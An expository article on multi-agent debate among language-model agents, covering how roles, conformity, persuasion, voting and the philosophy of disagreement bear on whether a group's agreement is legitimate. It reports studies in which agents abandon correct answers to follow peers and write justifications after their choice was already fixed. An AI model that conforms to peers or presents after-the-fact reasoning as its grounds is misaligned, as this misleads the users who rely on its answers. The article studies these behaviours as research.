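# Distinct Roles and Correct Consensus in Groups of AI Agents

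## How agents with different roles reach one answer

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. Each agent is a copy of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, with instructions (the prompt) written by its users. The agents in a group may all run on one model or on models from different developers. Researchers took up the procedure in 2023 because a model working alone often states invented facts with confidence or makes invalid leaps in its reasoning, and another agent might catch these errors.

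In many of these groups, the agents have different roles. For example, one proposes an answer and another looks for faults in it. The group must still give a single answer, and only one is correct for a question in arithmetic or anatomy.

### One question, three agents

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three copies of ChatGPT a puzzle about a cube. Each of the six faces has a positive integer on it, and each of the eight corners is labelled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. The copies had to work out whether the face numbers add up to 18, 13, 1001 or 31.

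If the pairs of numbers on opposite faces are a and b, c and d, and e and f, the sum of the eight products is (a + b)(c + d)(e + f). This sum is 1001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. Each bracket is at least 2, so the brackets must be 7, 11 and 13, and the six numbers add up to 31.

Each agent first answers with only the question in its prompt. A program then copies each agent's response, including its reasoning, into the prompts of the other two, with an instruction to use it to write an updated answer. In this example, the three copies of the model first answered 18, 1001 and 31, and all three answered 31 after the exchange. Researchers can repeat the exchange and revision for as many rounds as they are willing to pay for. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds.

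Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the procedure down compactly. Let $q$ be the question, $l_i$ the model behind agent $i$, and $g_i^t$ the response of that agent in round $t$. Then

$$g_i^0 \sim l_i(P_{\text{start}}(q)), \qquad g_i^t \sim l_i(P_{\text{debate}}(q, \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}, g_i^{t-1})),$$

where $P_{\text{start}}$ and $P_{\text{debate}}$ are the two prompts. The tilde means that a response is a random draw, so an agent may change its answer simply because someone asked it again. All agents revise at the same moment, using the messages of the round before, and two agents who each find the other convincing can therefore swap answers and pass one another. After the last round the researchers take the majority answer.

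Voting can produce one answer without any conversation between agents. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had one model answer the same question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and kept the most common answer. Given the sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, this method, which they called self-consistency, returns the answer $a$ that maximises the vote count $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$. They reasoned that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that sample gave no further gain, because the model assigned similar probabilities to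 its correct and incorrect solutions.

If most samples contain the same mistake, the vote returns it. But voting is simple and takes little compute, so anyone who claims that conversation helps has to show that it beats a vote. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and found that debate systems did not reliably do better. On the cube puzzle, a vote on the first answers would have failed because it was tied, with one vote for each of three answers.

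A group can also reach one answer through a judge, an agent that reads the exchange and issues the answer. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) call groups of equal debaters decentralised and groups with a judge centralised. The debaters in a centralised group need not agree, but the quality of the answer depends on one agent's reading of the exchange.

### Two designs from 2023

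Du and colleagues' design, known in the literature as Society of Minds, is named after Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Its agents are equals that run on the same model with the same prompt, and none is assigned to object. The design aims to reduce invented facts and faulty reasoning by comparing the agents' answers and treating disagreement as a reason for suspicion. In one test, the agents wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists, and accuracy rose from 66.0% for a single agent to 73.8% after debate.

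On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0%, a vote among several agents 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, in the same order. Each test had 100 problems, with standard errors of up to nearly five points. Debate's lead over voting is therefore fairly convincing on arithmetic but could be luck on the word problems.

In one of their transcripts, discussion led to a correct answer that neither model had first proposed, which a vote between their initial answers could not have done. The problem asks how long Carla takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if her computer restarts at 40%, which takes 20 minutes, and she then has to begin the download again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the interrupted download,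 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and got the correct total of 160.

The procedure does not guarantee agreement, but the agents nearly always reached it. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that this came from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently confirmed it.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) addresses another problem, which it calls Degeneration-of-Thought. Once a model is confident in an answer, further self-reflection yields no new ideas, so the model tends to restate the answer even if it is wrong. Liang and colleagues attribute this to biases learned in training, rigidity and a lack of outside feedback. Their solution is to add an agent that argues against the first.

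An affirmative debater states its view, and a negative debater, instructed to disagree, gives its own answer and reasons. They take turns, each with the whole debate so far in its prompt. After every round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged, and the debate stops if one has. If none has emerged after three rounds, the judge extracts the best answer it can from the record.

A puzzle about two circles shows the design at work. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of it without slipping. How many times does A revolve? The tempting answer is 3, the ratio of the circumferences, and a single model gave it, reviewed its own work and gave it again. The negative debater objected that A also turns once by travelling around B, which makes 4, and the judge agreed. (The centre of A travels a circle of radius 4r, hence a distance of 8πr, and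 each revolution covers 2πr.)

Liang and colleagues collected 200 such questions, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 28.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. Self-consistency barely helped, at 29.5%, as expected when the wrong answer is the most common one. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% without debate, so debate did not make up for GPT-3.5's weaker ability.

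The judge was less dependable than the diagram suggests. GPT-4 judged two sets of 200 debates between a GPT-4 debater and a GPT-3.5 debater. The GPT-4 debater won 136 debates when it argued the negative and 120 when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the judge favouring its own model. They may be right, but GPT-4 was also the better debater, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation is correct.

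The two designs therefore suit different errors. Society of Minds relies on copies of a model making different mistakes, which can be found by comparing their answers. The affirmative-negative design is for mistakes that every copy would make. Because the copies would all give the same wrong answer, the design assigns an agent to disagree.

### What can differ between agents

Agents can differ in at least four ways, which the literature doesn't distinguish carefully. An agent's role is its task in the group, such as proposing, criticizing, arguing for one side, or judging. Its persona is a character or manner that the prompt gives it. Its way of speaking is its tone and wording, and its position is the answer it holds at a given moment. For example, Smit and colleagues call the affirmative-negative design "Multi-Persona", although its debaters differ mainly in their task.

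A persona may or may not affect the position an agent takes. Du and colleagues gave their agents the personas of a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on a hundred exam questions went from 71.1% to 74.2%, a difference too small to interpret at that sample size. Yao and colleagues wrote eight graded prompts that range from a "troublemaker", ready to disagree, to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. These personas relate directly to whether an agent gives up its answer.

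Two more transcripts from Du and colleagues show, in opposite ways, that tone is a poor guide to an agent's position. In one, two agents wrote in the same style but gave different answers. They were asked for the total number of pieces of laundry in a hotel with 80 rooms, each with two sheets, one comforter, twice as many pillowcases as sheets and twice as many towels as pillowcases. Both agents listed the items for one room and then multiplied. One counted 15 pieces a room and correctly answered 1200. The other listed two pillowcases instead of four, counted 9 pieces a room and answered 720.

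The other transcript concerns a concert. Courtney reported an audience of 48, which overstated the true number by 20%. One agent found the correct answer, 48 / 1.2 = 40. Its peer took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first agent said its peer's answer was incorrect and explained why, but then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 and gave that as its own answer. The peer wrote that it agreed but kept its method, so both agents now made the same error despite what they had said about each other's answers.

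*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured how closely tone and position are linked in recent models. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions. On each turn, an agent was told to seek common ground (the friendly instruction), told to stress-test its peer's position (the hostile instruction), or given no instruction about tone. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of the friendly replies, depending on the make-up of the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% of the hostile ones. In the two-agent debates, they switched their answer in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. In one exchange, both agents rejected the statement that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under the hostile instruction, one attacked two of the other's reasons, but neither changed its answer.

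Even with strictly neutral prompts, most replies reported strong agreement, so the agents may have had little to disagree about. Qian therefore also privately instructed one agent to oppose its peer's central conclusion. The peer changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. These are questions of opinion with no correct answer, and agents may well change their positions more readily where an argument can expose a miscalculation, as they did in the laundry and concert examples.

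When a question has a correct answer, one has to follow the agents' positions. Yao and colleagues sort a group into four states: all agents are right, all hold the same wrong answer, they disagree and at least one is right, or they disagree and all are wrong. The cube group started with one agent right and ended with all of them agreeing on the correct answer. The concert pair also started with one agent right, but both ended with the same wrong answer, apart from some rounding.

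### Where the two aims conflict

A group needs agents that differ if it is to notice errors. If every agent holds the same wrong answer for the same reason, exchanging messages is unlikely to reveal the error. Agents also need to change their answers sometimes, since a mistaken agent that never does so stays mistaken however good the objection. But a revision can replace a wrong answer with a right one or a right answer with a wrong one. In the laundry case, one agent changed its answer from 720 to 1200 after reading its peer's list. In the concert case, one agent changed its answer from 40 to 38.4 after reading its peer's working.

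If the agents in both pairs had been told to keep their first answers, the concert agent would have kept its correct 40 and the laundry agent its incorrect 720. Each pair would have ended in a one-to-one tie that a vote could not break.

Let w be the share of agents that are wrong before a round, b the proportion of those that move to the correct answer, and h the proportion of correct agents that move to a wrong one. The share of correct agents then changes by wb − (1 − w)h. An instruction to stand firm is meant to reduce h, but if it makes agents less likely to change their answers in general, it also reduces b. The net effect then depends on how much each falls and on w.

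Instructing an agent to disagree can also lower accuracy. Smit and colleagues found that the affirmative-negative design was less accurate, averaged over their datasets, than its first debater's opening answer. They blamed the opponent, which contradicts that answer even when it is correct. Liang and colleagues' default prompt told the debaters that they need not fully agree, because the objective was to find the correct answer, whereas a stricter version demanded disagreement on every point. But an agent that is allowed to agree still has to judge when it should. The laundry agent and the concert agent each had a peer's confident, neatly set out worked solution in the prompt, and each could have judged whether to accept it only from the content of the argument.

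## When agreement between agents is legitimate

The laundry agent and the concert agent each adopted a peer's answer, which was correct in one case and wrong in the other. The outcomes alone don't show whether either agent had a good reason to switch, since an agent that copies whatever it reads would also have gone from 720 to 1200.

Agreement is legitimate if agents reach it by responding to reasons, or to evidence that a peer is reliable. It is entrainment if agents converge just because they were exposed to another agent's output, regardless of that output's merit. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) drew a similar distinction for people, between normative influence, which leads them to conform to what others expect of them, and informational influence, which leads them to accept what others say as evidence about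 the world. In the experiment, people who judged the lengths of lines followed a wrong majority less often when they answered anonymously, but some still followed it. Those people had nobody to please, so they presumably took the majority's answer as evidence.

A model's own account of why it changed its answer is not reliable enough to establish which influence caused the change, so researchers ask four questions about its behaviour. Would the agent have changed its answer without seeing its peers' answers? Does it respond to the quality of their arguments, and not only to the number of peers? Do its changes tend to be towards correct answers? Does it keep the new answer when asked privately? Each of these tests can miss something, and an agent can pass one while failing another.

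### Why a peer's answer can be a reason to move

Philosophers who study disagreement have given reasons to think that a change of answer can be justified without an argument. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines that he is one of five friends splitting a restaurant bill evenly. He works out in his head that each owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that he should now find the two figures about equally likely, although he knows nothing about how his friend reached hers.

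Another of his cases is directed at people who would rather agree to differ. Two doctors study the same patient and the same literature. One gives theory A, which calls for an excruciating treatment, a probability of 65%, and the other gives it 35%. The doctor who favours A can't accept that his colleague's judgement is equally well supported and still prescribe the treatment just because his own differs. He must either think that she has weighed the evidence badly or move his probability toward hers.

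A friend's different figure doesn't by itself show that she was unreliable on this occasion, because whether her figure is wrong is the matter in dispute. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which holds that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. If this view were false, Elga argues, you could come to believe that you are a better judge than your adviser simply by listing your disagreements and attributing most of them to her mistakes, without checking any.

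Copies of one model with the same prompt are peers in this sense, since there is no advance reason to think one more reliable than another. If every copy gave every answer the same weight, they would all come to favour the most common one. A vote returns that answer without any conversation, so under the equal weight view, exchanging answers alone has no advantage over voting.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly replied that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence from which the two people started. If one of them reasoned correctly from that evidence, her conclusion is better justified than the other's. On this view the concert agent, which had correctly divided 48 by 1.2, had more reason to stay at 40 than its peer had to stay at 38.4. But the peer would have thought the same of its own calculation. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, and *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin,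 2025) defends moving toward peers against critics who have declared the idea dead. In arithmetic, at least, the agents can check both answers against the reported figure of 48. Overstating 40 by 20% gives 48, while overstating 38.4 by 20% gives 46.08.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considered two people who reason perfectly and have the same prior probabilities but have seen different things. He proved that if their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. For the proof, let M be the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between them. M splits into groups of situations that the first person can't tell apart, and her probability for the claim is the same number, p, in every group. The probability of the claim given M is therefore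 also p. By the same steps, it also equals the second person's probability, q, so p = q.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two such people reach agreement. They take turns announcing their probabilities and revise them after each announcement. If each could have made only finitely many different observations, they reach the same probability in finitely many steps. They may still not have pooled what they know. Suppose two agents each see a different fair coin, and the claim is that the coins match. Whatever each agent sees, it announces a probability of 1/2. Neither learns anything from the other's announcement, so they continue to agree on 1/2, although either agent could let the other settle the question by saying whether its coin shows heads or tails.

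Copies of a model that read the same question are closer to the friends in the restaurant, because they have the same evidence and make mistakes in using it. The coin example fits better when agents read different documents. If those agents exchange only their answers, they can reach a stable agreement that leaves out most of what they know.

### Would the agent have changed without its peers?

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again, so researchers need a self-reflection control to find out what its peers contribute. In this control, agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers.

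Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built their experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* around such a control. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. The researchers had complete data for 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs, five per question.

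Each agent then answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Each condition was a separate call to the model that started from the same first answer, so none could affect the others. The agents changed their answers in 36.98% of pairs when they reconsidered alone, 46.85% when they saw answers, and 50.56% when they also saw reasoning. Most of the answer changes that an observer would see in a debate therefore also occur without one.

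Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to one of its peers' answers when it saw them. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable in the control, 960 (29.3%) met this definition. Counting every change in the answers-only condition would have given 2,436 cases.

The 36.98% applies to questions on which the five agents still disagreed despite having identical prompts and the least random setting of the model. These were mostly questions where the model's answers were unstable, so the figure is not a general rate of indecision. The rate also depends on the instruction and the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On the MMLU-Pro questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed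 11.91% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed 47.83%.

Some of the 960 changes counted as conformity may also have happened by chance. An agent that kept its answer in one solitary call might have changed it in another, and the answers it would be most likely to switch to are probably those its copies gave.

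Two agents can also converge because each drifts toward the same place. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, such as whether humans have free will or whether pizza is better than sushi. After each of five rounds, they measured each agent's opinion on a scale from −2 to 2. In simplified form, their model of how far agent $i$ moves is

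$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b - x_i) + \dots,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two opinions and $b$ is the position toward which the language model tends on that topic, whoever it is talking to. The remaining terms are a tendency to agree with any statement and a tendency of the second speaker to follow the first speaker's opening opinion. In the full version, all these effects can fade over the rounds.

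If $\alpha$ is zero, the agents ignore each other, but the gap between them is still multiplied by $1 - \beta$ in each round. With $\beta = 0.5$, agents that start at −2 and 2 are only 1 apart after two rounds. Brockers and colleagues tested six language models and found that, for most of them, the pull toward $b$ had the largest effect and the other agent had the second largest. An observer who measured only the gap would have attributed to the conversation much of the convergence that the model's own leanings caused.

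Comparing agents in a group with solitary agents can show that peers made a difference, but not that the difference was justified. An agent that changes its position only when it reads a peer's message may have followed the peer blindly or may have read a proof.

### Does the agent respond to arguments or to numbers?

The number of peers who agree with a GPT-4o agent clearly affects whether it keeps its answer. Hao and colleagues studied agents that started with the correct answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. When none of an agent's four peers shared that answer, 68.4% of the agents gave it up for a peer's after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. When three peers shared it, only 6.3% gave it up. The dependence remained when the prompt included the peers' reasoning, with rates of 95.9% and 6.5%.

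These messages came from ordinary debate, where the number of peers, their answers and their arguments all vary together. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues gave each agent a correct answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and had a single peer propose a fixed wrong answer. They varied only the text around the wrong answer. The table shows the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer.

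| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With an assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that does not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are a poor guide to ordinary debate, because the 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being misled. The differences between rows are more useful. Plausible false reasoning might well mislead a careful reader, but generic text, which gives no reason for the answer, still made GPT-4o 13.4 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer than a bare assertion did. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same text lowered adoption by 12 points, as one would expect of a reader that looks for an argument. The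 texts differ in length, so the results don't isolate the quality of the argument. In two other versions of the experiment, generic text had almost no effect on GPT-4o. False reasoning about the question was more persuasive than generic text in all of these comparisons.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when an agent settles on an answer. They assembled 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, so a change of answer can count as a correction or an error. For the other 700, the researchers could record only that an agent had changed its answer.

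Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model answer each question and then read one another's responses over three rounds. In the control, the agents went through the same number of rounds, but their prompts left out the peers' responses. The experiment used three small models whose internal workings can be inspected: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

These models normally write out their reasoning before they state an answer. Batra and colleagues collected the responses in which an agent had changed its answer, excluding questions with numerical answers. They removed the agent's reasoning and had the model complete the final-answer line directly after the prompt. If the most probable option matched the agent's new answer, the change was recoverable before the agent wrote any reasoning.

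In debate, this was true of 65.4% of changes for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma, compared with 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6% in the control. When the researchers compared debate and reflection on the same questions, the differences were still 40.9, 15.6 and 35.9 percentage points. For Qwen, they also replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. A neutral sentence repeated to the same length left the gap almost unchanged. Reasoning that Qwen had written about a different question reduced the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6, so irrelevant reasoning can undo the early choice.

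It would be easy to conclude that the agents copy their peers and then make up a justification. Another of Batra and colleagues' experiments complicates this. They took prompts in which at least one peer disagreed with the agent and removed either the peers' reasoning or the line with their final answer. As a measure of influence they used the margin

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $X$ is the agent's previous answer and $Y$ is the peer's. On Qwen, bare answers raised the margin by 0.59 over a prompt with no peers, and reasoning without the answer line raised it by 1.31. In other words, the answers multiplied the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning made up 69% of the two effects combined on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. On questions about values, its share was between 65.8% and 70.0% in all three models.

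These findings are compatible. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a peer's argument can affect its choice during reading, much as a person may be convinced by the time they finish reading a proof. The early read-out shows that the reasoning an agent writes afterwards is often not what changed its answer, but not that the agent ignored the argument it had just read.

The influence of reasoning also doesn't show that the agent judged it well. A worked solution usually makes its conclusion obvious even without the final line, so an agent shown "reasoning only" can still tell what its peer thinks. The experiment also compares reasoning with bare answers, but testing the agent's judgment requires comparing good reasoning with bad. We should expect agents to choose a new answer earlier in debate than in reflection, because in debate the answer is already in the prompt,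 while an agent that reconsiders alone has to come up with it. Both copying and honest persuasion would produce that pattern.

Cau and Pansanella (2025) deny in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (*EPJ Data Science*) that agents converge through blind conformity. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same simulation in more detail. In the simulation, 140 agents running on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B debated the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent had an opinion between 0 (strongly disagree) and 6 (strongly agree). Agents met in random pairs, and one tried to persuade the other, which could move its opinion by one step.

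The populations in Cau and colleagues' study converged, but the agents did not accept everything they heard. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from peers who agreed with the statement under discussion more than they did, and as few as 20% from peers who agreed with it less. When the researchers simulated agents that always give in, the population ended in a quite different state. These results are good evidence that the agents were not copying indiscriminately.

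But agents can be selective without responding to reasons. In some runs the statement was that the ship remains the same, and in others that it is completely different. Mistral agents converged on agreement with both. If they had found the better argument, they would have had to reject one of them. They seem to have favoured agreement itself, which is one of the biases that Brockers and colleagues separate from interaction. About a fifth of the persuaders' statements contained a logical fallacy, and in populations that started with evenly spread opinions, listeners changed their opinions after 54% to 71% of these. We can't tell how much the fallacies contributed without the rate for sound statements, but they plainly weren't much of an obstacle.

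### Do the changes favour correct answers?

If agents respond to good reasons, they should switch from wrong answers to correct ones (beneficial adoption) more often than from correct answers to wrong ones (harmful adoption). Hao and colleagues found 960 cases of conformity, of which 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Another 487 agents resisted their peers' bare answers but adopted one when they also saw the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were beneficial, 166 were harmful, and 175 were from one wrong answer to another, so on balance the reasoning did not make these agents more accurate.

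These counts depend partly on which answers were available, because an agent can't adopt a correct answer that none of its peers has. Of the agents that were wrong at first and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49.2% had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a majority of correct peers. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started out correct with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. With reasoning in the prompt, beneficial adoption was then more common than harmful adoption, at 40.42% against 32.09%, and the margin was similar with answers alone. GPT-4o does have some tendency to adopt correct answers when its peers have them. Beneficial conformity was also more common than harmful conformity for the other models and question sets, but those differences were too uncertain to establish a direction.

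They then controlled the peers' answers directly. They chose 250 questions on which an agent had started out wrong and showed it the bare answers of four peers. When no peer was correct, 5.6% of the agents ended up correct. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Much of this is a response to how many peers give an answer. When one peer was correct and three shared a wrong answer, agents seldom chose the correct one. But when two peers gave the correct answer and two gave the same wrong one, neither of which was the agent's own, 61.2% of agents chose the correct answer, even though counting alone gave them no reason to prefer it. The peers' answers may have prompted the agents to reconsider an option and recognize it as correct.

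These figures describe individual agents, but users of a group usually want its joint answer. On the 1,040 disputed questions, individual accuracy was 36.88% at the start, 42.17% after solitary reconsideration and 45.87% after agents read their peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 76.22% of the time at the start and 77.35% of the time after either solitary reconsideration or reading peers' reasoning. Compared with solitary reconsideration, reading peers' reasoning corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens, the units of text in which developers measure and charge for model use.

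Individual agents can become more accurate without improving the group's answer. Suppose three of five agents are correct and the other two then join them. Individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority vote was already correct. On another question, one agent switching from the correct answer to a wrong one may be enough to turn a correct majority of three into a minority. Hao and colleagues also instructed the agents most likely to follow their peers to be more independent, which reduced both helpful and harmful adoption of peers' answers. Their experiments used one round of exchange among copies of a single model, so longer debates or groups of different models could turn out differently.

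Accuracy can't serve as a test if nobody knows the correct answer. For debates on politics and city planning, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating the process instead in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. They consider agreement desirable only if it comes from sustained, reasoned discussion, a condition they call conditional convergence. One of their measures, responsiveness, records whether an agent moves closer to the rest of the group. Another model scores how well the agent justifies its position, so unsupported changes count for less. On questions with known answers, groups with better process scores were more often correct, particularly where they had recovered from a wrong majority.

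However, the score for justification depends on the text that an agent writes when it changes position. Batra and colleagues' read-out suggests that the agent has often made its choice before it writes that text. An agent that follows the majority and then defends its new position skilfully would score well on responsiveness.

Pitre and colleagues also penalize groups that converge all at once. Their measure of balance contains the factor $1 - C_{\max}/C_{\text{total}}$, where $C_{\text{total}}$ is the total reduction in disagreement and $C_{\max}$ is the largest reduction in any one round. If all the convergence happens in one round, the factor is close to zero. The penalty makes sense for a planning dispute in which each side has legitimate interests. But the three agents in the cube puzzle went from three different answers to the correct one in a single round, and a valid factorization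 of 1001 is a good reason to agree quickly.

### Does the agent hold the answer in private?

People sometimes agree in a meeting and return to their own opinion afterwards. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, looked for the same behaviour in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model. They put agents with different assigned nationalities in groups of five and gave them survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered alone, discussed the question with its group, and then answered alone again. If an agent gave the same answer before and after the discussion but said something different during it, the researchers interpreted this as conformity to peer pressure.

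In some groups, three agents shared an opinion and the other two each had a different one. After a debate, 24.19% of the agents that had been alone in their opinion still gave it in private. On average, 64% of what these agents said during the discussion was something other than that opinion. This happened even though the debate instructions told agents to stand firm in their beliefs.

The agent that opened a discussion often abandoned its opinion before anyone else had spoken. It knew only the other participants' nationalities, so their arguments or answers can't have caused the change.

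The private answers are an imperfect record of what an agent believes, though. After the debates, 15.59% of them matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything any agent had said. These were also questions of opinion, and the model tested is now several generations old.

Private interviews have a further difficulty when the agent is a language model, because apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in its prompt. In Baltaji and colleagues' interviews, the prompt still contained the discussion, which could keep influencing the answer with no audience present. Deleting the discussion would also have removed the arguments, including any good ones, and the agent would simply have answered the question afresh. A private interview can expose an agent that gives the group one answer and the interviewer another, but it would miss an agent that has copied a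 wrong answer and keeps repeating it.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent defers to a peer with a better record, without following the peer's argument. Christensen takes this to be reasonable, and in the 2006 preprint of his paper, Elga extends the equal weight view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself. His rule, as *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes it, is that your probability for a disputed claim should equal your prior conditional probability, meaning the one you would have given before you thought the claim through. Take a question with two possible answers, an agent that is right with probability $p$ and a peer that is right with probability $r$. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the agent is the one in the right is

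$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + r(1-p)}.$$

When two agents with equal records disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right. If one agent is right 70% of the time and its peer 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the first agent has about a 21% chance of being right when they disagree. It should defer, although it would then fail a test that looked only at its response to arguments. This deference is legitimate because a good record is evidence of reliability.

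This agent's group would score very badly on Pitre and colleagues' measure of influence, which is lowest when all agents influence one another equally and highest when all the influence comes from one of them, as it would if everyone deferred to the best-informed agent. But the measure is intended for groups in which every agent should have an equal say. In groups that are looking for a correct answer, the important question is whether the agent's track record is real. Copies of the same model have no separate records to compare. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record swayed all three of their models, but the agents had no evidence for that record beyond the statement in the prompt.

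It can also be reasonable for an agent to join a majority without reading its arguments. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question and their errors are independent, an agent that finds all four peers against it should put the odds in their favour at nearly 13 to 1. But this calculation assumes that each agent is usually right and that their errors are independent, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. On the disputed questions in Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents' initial answers were right only 36.88% of the time. Joining the majority corrected most of the agents that the researchers placed opposite three correct peers, but it also led most agents who alone had the correct answer to abandon it. Whether it is reasonable to join an unread majority therefore depends on how often such majorities are right on that kind of question, which an agent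 can't learn by counting its peers.

Finally, an agent may reach the correct answer by copying. The laundry agent may have compared the two lists and noticed that it had counted too few pillowcases, or it may have copied its peer's total and working. Its final answer is the same either way. One could distinguish the two cases by rerunning the exchange with an error in the peer's list and checking whether the agent still adopts the peer's total. If it does, its correct answer depended entirely on its peer being right. The group hasn't lost any accuracy on that question, but it has only one agent's count, which nobody has checked.

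## How much evidence an agreement carries

Two separate counts of the hotel's laundry that both came to 1200 would be much stronger evidence than one count and a copy of it. The strength of an agreement as evidence therefore depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### When a vote corrects errors

If three agents answer a question with two options, each is right 70% of the time, and they make mistakes independently, then all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents it is right 83.7% of the time, and with twenty-five, 98%.

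The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the group grows. Voting lowers accuracy when every voter is right less than half the time. For example, three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35.2% of the time.

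*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) shows that if N independent agents are each right with a probability p above one half, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most $e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$. For 100 agents who are each right 70% of the time, this limit is about 0.03%. With more than two options, the correct answer only has to be more likely than any other single answer. If each agent gives it 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, it will almost certainly win a large enough vote. But a wrong answer will win just as reliably if it is the most likely one, as can happen with puzzles like the one about the two circles.

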